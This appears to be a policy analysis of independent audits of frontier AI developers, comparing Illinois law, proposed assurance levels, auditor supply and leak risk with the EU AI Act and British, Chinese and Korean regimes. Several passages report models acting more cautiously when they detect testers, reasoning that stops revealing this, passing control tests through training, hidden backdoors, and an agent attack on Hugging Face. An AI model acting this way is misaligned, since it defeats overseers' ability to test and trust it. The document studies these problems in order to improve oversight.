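Developers began signing agreements with outside assessors in the fall of 2026, though not for the audits that Illinois will require. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI reached on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit AI laboratory Transluce. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

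Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This makes its work closer to consulting than to auditing, and Mowshowitz likens it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the owners of a small audit firm might hope to sell it to a client, and rules on fees do not address that conflict of interest.

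OpenAI says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

Anthropic has also pledged to embed evaluators, which raises the same worry as California's AB 1, that evaluators will become too close to the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the idea was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But being close to the company also helps evaluators learn what is going on there. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares the worry but told Krywko that auditors need access to people above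 all. A sensible compromise would be to embed evaluators but rotate them regularly.

The six companies that signed the accord promised to hire external auditors. When Stan reported on it on December 6, apparently only OpenAI had named any, and it had named four assessors. No American government appears to have accredited a frontier AI auditor.

### Too few auditors?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluations employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, but they work for a government and are not for hire.

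Nobody will know how many companies Illinois covers until they register in 2027. The six in the accord, plus Amazon, Microsoft and a few foreign developers, would make about a dozen. Apollo's team of six worked for four months, or two person-years, mostly on a single kind of risk. Doing the same at a dozen companies would take 24 person-years. If a full adequacy review took four times as much work, to cover weapons, cyberattacks and security as well, it would need nearly 100 full-time people every year, which could be much of the specialist workforce outside government.

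A compliance audit needs far fewer specialists, because ordinary auditors can do most of the work and call in an expert to judge whether the company ran its tests properly. Brundage and colleagues think existing auditors could probably cover most developers at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest. Chiodo, however, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit work that none of its members understand. By that standard the shortage is severe, since auditors would have to compete with developers for the same people.

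The argument against an early mandate is that developers would have to hire auditors even if no good ones were available. Poorly qualified firms would then do the audits, and their methods could become accepted practice. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also warn that asking auditors for more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

Malackowski and Malackowski reply that professions form after the need for them appears. They cite the 1894 laboratory that became UL and the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which built up a profession of independent auditors. Both help run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that would benefit from demand for auditors. Their examples are weaker than they seem. An insurance investigator started the laboratory because electrical fires were costing insurers money, not because a law required inspections. When the securities laws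 passed, there were already thousands of accountants who agreed on much of their craft.

Still, requiring audits draws more people into the work, because an accounting firm has little reason to train a team for audits that nobody has to buy. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. Illinois left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audit duty, which is probably enough time to prepare for compliance audits of a dozen companies. An adequacy review in 2028 would be much harder to staff well.

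The FRONTIER Act tries to tie its adequacy review to the supply of IVOs. The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". The wording is flawed, because one IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, so lawmakers would at least learn of a shortage.

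### An auditor of auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed American companies, inspects audit firms' work, and can fine or ban firms that fall short. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit body for AI. It would accredit auditors, publish analyses of the market, and sometimes have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete for staff with AI developers.

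An accreditation body that inspected auditors' files could check whether they had done careful work. Readers of a redacted report can't do this, and better audit clauses wouldn't change that. A firm that risked losing its accreditation, and with it all its clients, would also have less reason to please any one of them.

The main objection is capture, meaning that the overseer comes to serve the people it is supposed to supervise. Experts are scarce, so its inspectors would probably come from the evaluators and developers whose work they would judge, and many would expect to go back. A government could also use accreditation to exclude auditors it disliked, a realistic concern because White House officials already distrust some evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose filling much of the board with people from outside both industries, drawing money from several sources and letting more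 than one government appoint and remove members. Several governments would be harder to capture than one, but they would take longer to agree.

The other objection is that a new body would take time to set up, since it needs legislation, staff and standards, while AI methods can change within months. An overseer that certified last year's methods might discourage better ones. Brundage and colleagues want the body to set the goals of an audit and leave the techniques flexible. Until the body exists, they suggest that developers, insurers, investors and philanthropists pay for independent studies of audit quality, including whether two auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

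Illinois could move toward oversight without waiting for Congress. Its act requires the state's emergency agency to report every year from January 2029, with any changes to the law it recommends. The first report is due a year after the audit duty begins, so the agency may have only a few redacted reports to judge by.

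## What auditors can see and how they test a developer's claims

Even a competent and independent auditor can judge a developer only on the evidence it gets. Suppose a company says its staff tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons when its safeguards were turned off. It says the model scored 31%, below the company's threshold of 50%, and that a committee considered the result before approving the release. An auditor can check these claims in several ways, but no single method covers all of them.

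### Checking one claim

Documents such as the safety framework, the test report and the committee's minutes are the natural place to start. Auditors can use them to check that the company had a procedure, that someone signed the approval and that the dates are in the right order, but not that events happened as staff recorded them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on a single internal document, the risk report itself. They could judge whether its arguments held together, but could not compare them with the underlying records. More documents may not help, either. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

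In interviews, staff can tell an auditor which documents matter and whether a committee discussed a test score or just signed the form. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers, as Homewood and colleagues note, though others may censor themselves. Interviews are therefore better for finding problems than for showing that there are none. They also can't establish a test score, because people misremember numbers.

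Logs, the records that computers make automatically, can settle many questions of fact. They might show that the test ran on March 3 on the same version that the company released. They might also show a second run, with a score of 55%, that is missing from the test report. But the company decides what its computers record, and auditors can't use one system's logs to learn about a system they have never heard of. To find hidden projects, auditors can add up how the company used its computing power and check whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a major training run. Brundage and colleagues consider this accounting technically difficult and expect auditors to take the company's figures largely on trust for now.

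An auditor can also rerun the test. If the model scores about 31% again, the company probably reported its result honestly. But a rerun repeats any flaw in the test, so if the questions were too easy or irrelevant, the second score will be as misleading as the first. Auditors can add their own questions, which the company has not seen. They also need to check that the company gave them the model that customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models.

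A public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others, so a low score on the public version might mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it declined to answer. Testing a version without these safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model after defeating them. It doesn't show how hard they are to defeat, so the auditor has to attack the public version as well.

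Finally, an auditor can look inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words, and can train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the internal calculations.

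### How much does a look inside help?

The value of internal access depends on the claim being tested. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could access and how many queries it could make. In the two tasks that involved deception, they scored each network by its probability of ranking a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

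In one of these, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. It could detect the substitution only if it could see something of how the model had reached its answer.

In the other, the auditor had to spot lies told by four large language models. It scored an average of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the models' inner layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on. An auditor of a real model would often face unfamiliar kinds of deception, so these tools can't yet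 certify that a model is honest.

In a third task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, and the score was the size of its error. More queries and a larger network helped more than internal access did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify data and computing power as well as access. That seems right, although two of their three tasks used very small models and the third used benchmark data.

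### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine these kinds of evidence into packages. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust | Length and cost | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its practices; that it has no undisclosed systems | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible |
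| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; decision records, samples of logs and detailed safety arguments; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with better protection of secrets and more standard methods |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
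| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The AAL-2 auditor could catch sloppiness and selective reporting but would probably miss a careful fraud. AAL-4 is meant for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

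Audits at the higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit of one chatbot can be correct and still mislead readers if the company's staff use a more powerful, less restricted model. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and an auditor at AAL-1 can do little about it.

AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, looks affordable. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. AAL-2 also looks more practical than it did in January, because Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It may be less practical at a company that resists an audit.

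### Where Illinois falls on the scale

The Illinois act is hard to match to a single AAL because its access clause covers documents well but barely covers models. The auditor's right to "reasonably necessary" materials could extend to decision records and test logs from across the company, which is close to AAL-2. But the act gives no express right to test a model, and even AAL-1 includes access to several versions of a model, with the filters on and off.

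The guaranteed minimum is therefore AAL-1 at best, since an auditor who can't test a model has to rely on the company's own results. This matters less in a compliance audit than it would in an adequacy review, because the auditor can check the logs to see whether the company ran a promised test. If the contract added interviews and grey-box access, an Illinois audit could reach AAL-2. The federal FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would start closer to that level, because the bill gives auditors access to personnel and systems.

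### Auditors as a route for leaks

Developers object that each auditor who sees their secrets is another way for those secrets to leak. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and a leak of training methods to a rival can't be undone. The shortage of auditors increases the risk, because the same few firms would see the secrets of several competitors.

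The risk is real, but its size is hard to judge. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year, and the count covers far more than auditors, but a single theft of weights could be very damaging. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

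The most effective reply is that auditors rarely need to take anything away. They can query a model on the company's own servers without a copy of the weights, and read sensitive documents on company premises or on a laptop that the company monitors. The company can record which files each person opens and limit each auditor to the files needed for one task. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who are allowed to see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions those secrets could influence. An AI auditor could likewise let two vetted specialists examine the biological tests while the rest of the team sees only the specialists' conclusions.

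A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system, can let an auditor run private questions on a private model without the auditor or the developer seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

With these protections, a few vetted auditors should add little to the risk that a company already accepts from its own staff. An audit may reduce the total risk by finding weaknesses in the company's security.

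### When protection becomes obstruction

A company that wanted to hinder an audit could use the same measures. It could require the auditor to travel to a reading room, forbid notes, allow only a few days to read thousands of pages, and cite confidentiality to avoid difficult questions. Each restriction might be defensible alone, but together they could leave the auditor with very little evidence.

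Outside investigators may work under strict limits, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Holding the review on site was a reasonable way to protect secrets, but without the model the investigators could not test their explanations of what it had done.

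Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two further measures under discussion at Anthropic and OpenAI: having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and requiring evaluators to agree not to work at two developers at once. Observers could prevent theft, but they might also learn the test questions and discourage staff from speaking freely. The agreement would make it harder for one company's secrets to reach another, but it would also make scarce specialists unavailable to other developers and prevent them from comparing companies.

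Some of the information that developers keep secret is evidence auditors need. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it can't share publicly, and an auditor looking for a hidden training run would need it. Letting auditors see such information under strict conditions solves most of the problem. Deciding what they may publish is harder. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes secret details but lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). At Anthropic, METR could also say whether its findings depended on the material that was cut.

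A company should be able to redact some material, since an unredacted report could contain instructions for an attack. Chiodo, however, told Krywko that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Someone other than the company should at least be able to challenge a restriction. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal, much as financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds records. The Illinois act provides no mediator, but its auditors must describe the nature of the information they reviewed, and they could use that part of the report to list what the developer did not let them see.

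### Ten times the task length in a year

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. At that rate, if the best model at one audit had a time horizon of 24 hours, the best model at an audit a year later would have one of about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

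Annual audits used to leave a much smaller gap. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), which is a factor of 3.3 a year. At the current pace, it grows about that much in six months and by a factor of 1.8 in three. Publishing delays widen the gap. If an auditor finishes gathering evidence in June and the report is published in November, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2.6 in the meantime.

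METR's tasks are largely about software, so these figures don't mean that models become ten times as dangerous each year. In January, METR also cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks and that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Still, a test that was too hard for every model last year may be easy for this year's, and last year's safeguards may no longer be adequate.

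An annual audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how the company controls access to its model weights. It also suits questions about the past, such as whether the company followed its safety framework the previous year, because the answers don't change. Annual compliance audits are therefore easier to defend than annual judgments of safety. Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every 12 months even for companies that want a comprehensive one.

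Reviews triggered by events can keep pace with the models. A company that releases models in February, May and September would face three reviews that year, plus another after any serious incident. But the trigger is hard to define. If only public releases count, staff may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone reviews it. Giving an existing model a new tool or loosening a filter may also make it more dangerous without triggering a review. And an auditor reviewing a model before release is under heavy pressure to finish quickly, because every extra week delays a valuable product.

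Continuous monitoring can catch those small changes. Software could check every day that the model serving customers is the one the auditor tested, and send an alert if someone switched off a filter. But it can detect only what a computer can measure, so it would not detect that managers had stopped listening to the safety team. It also needs a permanent connection to the company's systems, which again raises the concern about leaks.

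Brundage and colleagues recommend combining all three and matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. They also recommend that audit conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, an auditor might state that a conclusion holds only for one version of a model with its present filters. Illinois requires nothing like this, so a developer could keep citing a favorable report long after replacing every model it covers.

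### Why passing a test does not prove safety

Testers can show that a model is able to give working instructions for an attack by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may still be able to, because someone with more time or a cleverer prompt might succeed. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box testers can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

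Even a large test can miss rare failures. If an auditor makes 1,000 random requests and gets no dangerous answers, the auditor can conclude by a standard statistical rule, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.3%. At 0.3%, a service handling 10 million similar requests would give 30,000 dangerous answers. Attackers also look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

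A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In August 2026, Transluce, the nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models given the same tasks answered more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, and that newer models' reasoning no longer does. Reading a model's reasoning has therefore become a less reliable way to catch this behavior.

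Training can produce a similar problem even when the model does not recognize the tester. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report good results on tests of whether models try to undermine human control, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring this danger.

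Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, for example by examining records of ordinary use. This makes it harder for a model to behave differently under testing, but Steinhardt objects that it can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would need evidence from both deliberate tests and ordinary use, and should state in the report how hard the testers tried and what they could not rule out.

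## Outside checks under the EU AI Act and in other countries

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, developers of the most capable AI models assess their own models and are not required to hire an auditor every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, acting through its AI Office, can demand the developers' evidence, test the models itself and fine the companies.

### What Article 55 requires

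The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test, so the start-up imagined earlier, with $200 million in sales, would be exempt from the Illinois audit but would have to follow these rules if it offered its model in the EU.

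The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

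Providers may do all of this with their own staff. Under Article 53, they must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. EU officials can therefore learn much more about a model than Illinois officials can, but no independent person has to confirm what the provider tells them.

The rules also focus on models that reach the European market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that kept its most powerful model for its own staff could argue that Article 55 does not apply to that model. Illinois, by contrast, requires safety frameworks to cover internal use.

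### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 55 has little detail on how to carry out these duties. More is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. Under its Safety and Security chapter, each company that signs the Code commits to writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The company chooses its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but it must include them in the framework and justify them.

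A signatory reviews its framework at least every 12 months. It has to judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks it expects over the next year and whether the company followed it, and it has to list every lapse and the reason. This review is broader than the Illinois audit, but the company is assessing itself.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code's appendices. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation.

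There are two exceptions. The first lets a company skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. For example, if a developer releases a large model in May after an outside evaluation, then a smaller and cheaper version in August that scores no higher on any dangerous ability, repeating all the tests would be wasteful. However, the developer decides whether the two models are similar enough, and it has an interest in finding that they are.

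The other exception applies if the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may need this exception often because there are so few specialists. With the exception, they don't have to hire unqualified people just to comply, but they also have less reason to search hard.

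The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and again when certain changes occur, so the checks happen at those points rather than on a fixed schedule. Evaluators examine the model, so they might discover that it can help plan a cyberattack, but they would have no particular right to read the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. An Illinois auditor could ask for those minutes, though the auditor has no express right to test the model. From 2028, the largest developers that have signed the code will need both kinds of check, and the auditor could use the evaluator's report as evidence.

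### Who has signed and what it changes

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Commission's list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

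For companies that sign the code, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow it, which makes enforcement more predictable. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that they do. Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

By its own terms, the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a signatory complies with the act, and according to a 2026 amendment to the act, such codes have limited legal effect. Not every promise in the code is legally binding. If a signatory had no good excuse for failing to hire an outside evaluator, the Commission could still fine it only by showing that it had breached the act, for example because its testing fell short of Article 55. In Illinois, a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its own framework.

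### What the Commission can do itself

Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

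In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how these evaluations will work. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for the same access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which would stop the company from learning the test questions. These rights are far stronger than those of an Illinois auditor.

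The Commission chooses the experts, normally from people who answer a public call, though it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Work for Google could therefore weigh against an expert whom the Commission wanted to examine OpenAI.

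This is stricter than the Illinois ban on financial interests, but it could exclude many of the best candidates. Apollo Research, for example, would have to explain its contract with OpenAI if the Commission wanted its help in 2027. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but doesn't disqualify experts who have them, which gives the Commission flexibility it will probably need.

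After an evaluation, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the act.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, or 300 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation. A provider can be fined for breaching the act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. Before it is fined, it has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and afterwards it can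 ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), a year after the duties themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026). That is about a third of the number of technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to issue fines.

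The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

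It may stay that way in most cases. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if discussions are not enough. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model. Discussions can fix a problem faster than a lawsuit, and a small office has few alternatives. But they are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the office is persuading companies to improve or accepting their explanations.

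The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public in July, was an early test of the system. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His complaint points to a weakness in any system in which officials decide when to investigate, because they must first learn that something has happened. A yearly audit takes place whether or not they know of an incident.

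### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments add no audit requirement for general-purpose models, but they make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems (products such as chatbots) built by the developer of the underlying model.

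For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and appoint independent auditors to help. A company that resists an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Officials can enter premises only within the EU, so they could search an American developer's office in Dublin but not its San Francisco headquarters, where most of the important decisions are probably made.

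The Omnibus also says that the AI Office should have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

### Approval by notified bodies

The AI Act does require outside approval for some "high-risk" AI systems, which are covered by a separate set of rules. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that act as safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

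For most uses on the act's list, including hiring, the company performs this assessment itself. Biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, may need a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to test products or inspect how companies make them. Many products that contain AI also need one because older product laws require it. The maker of software that detects tumors in medical scans, for example, would often choose and pay a notified body, then wait for a certificate.

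A notified body has more influence than an Illinois auditor because the manufacturer can't sell the product without the body's certificate. But the notified body examines a particular product for a particular use. If the tumor software ran on a frontier model, the notified body would check whether the software found tumors reliably and whether doctors could overrule it, but would have no reason to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

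The Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point. The delay supports the warning that lawmakers can require checks on AI before anyone has agreed on what to check. Illinois avoided this problem by letting developers write most of their own criteria, but this makes the audit less demanding.

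### Britain's skilled persons

British financial regulators can order an outside review of a firm at their discretion. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", often an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator decides what the report will cover, and either appoints the reviewer or approves one the firm proposes. The firm pays for the review, and its staff must give the reviewer reasonable help.

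In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority used this power to find out how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment. The authority received the full report but at first published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018.

Britain extended the idea to online services in the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 104 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, obtain a skilled person's report when it suspects a breach or wants to understand the risk of one. The act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but it deals with illegal content and protecting children, not the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law addresses.

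Ordering reviews one at a time would save scarce experts for the frontier AI companies and questions that worry officials most. It would also stop a developer from shopping for a lenient reviewer. But the regulator would have to know enough to ask the right question. A skilled person asked about cybersecurity might never look at biological tests.

### China's tests before launch

China checks AI services before the public can use them. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside organization.

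Chinese officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were questioning models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and reviewing training data, and that some had visited a company's office to do so. The authorities can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

China's rules set numerical pass marks, which Western frameworks mostly lack. The technical requirements issued in 2024 called for a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. An auditor could apply these requirements with little dispute, but they mainly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and similar problems. It would be intolerable for a model to answer 5% of requests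 for instructions on making a pathogen. China's rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model used only internally.

### South Korea's reports to the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to American law in the risks it covers. Article 32 requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

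No outsider has to verify those results. Under another article, companies should try to get "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or lending, verified or certified, but they don't have to succeed. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, the order would matter mainly because of the publicity.

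### How Illinois compares

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who receives the full findings | What the authority may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | Sue for penalties |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Developer | Developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office | Demand more evidence or evaluate the model itself |
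| Evaluation by the European Commission | Commission | Commission | Order safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; impose fines |
| EU notified body | Usually the manufacturer | Manufacturer; authorities can request the documents | Order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| British skilled person's report | Regulator, or the firm with its approval | Regulator | Use its ordinary powers, including fines |
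| Chinese security assessment | Company for its own assessment, officials for their tests | Internet regulator | Order corrections or suspend the service |
| South Korean safety report | No outside checker required | Ministry, from the developer | Order the company to stop or correct a violation |

Illinois is unusual in requiring frontier developers to undergo regular outside checks of their conduct and to publish the auditor's reports. The EU has no equivalent public report. The code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where that would help to manage risk, but the AI Office's discussions with companies remain confidential.

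The EU can do more than Illinois once someone finds a problem. Suppose an outsider discovers that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are easy to defeat, even though the developer followed its own framework. In Illinois, the auditor could describe any weakness in internal controls, but the Attorney General would probably have no violation to take to court. In the EU, the Commission could test the safeguards, decide that they were inadequate and order the developer to improve them or withdraw the model.

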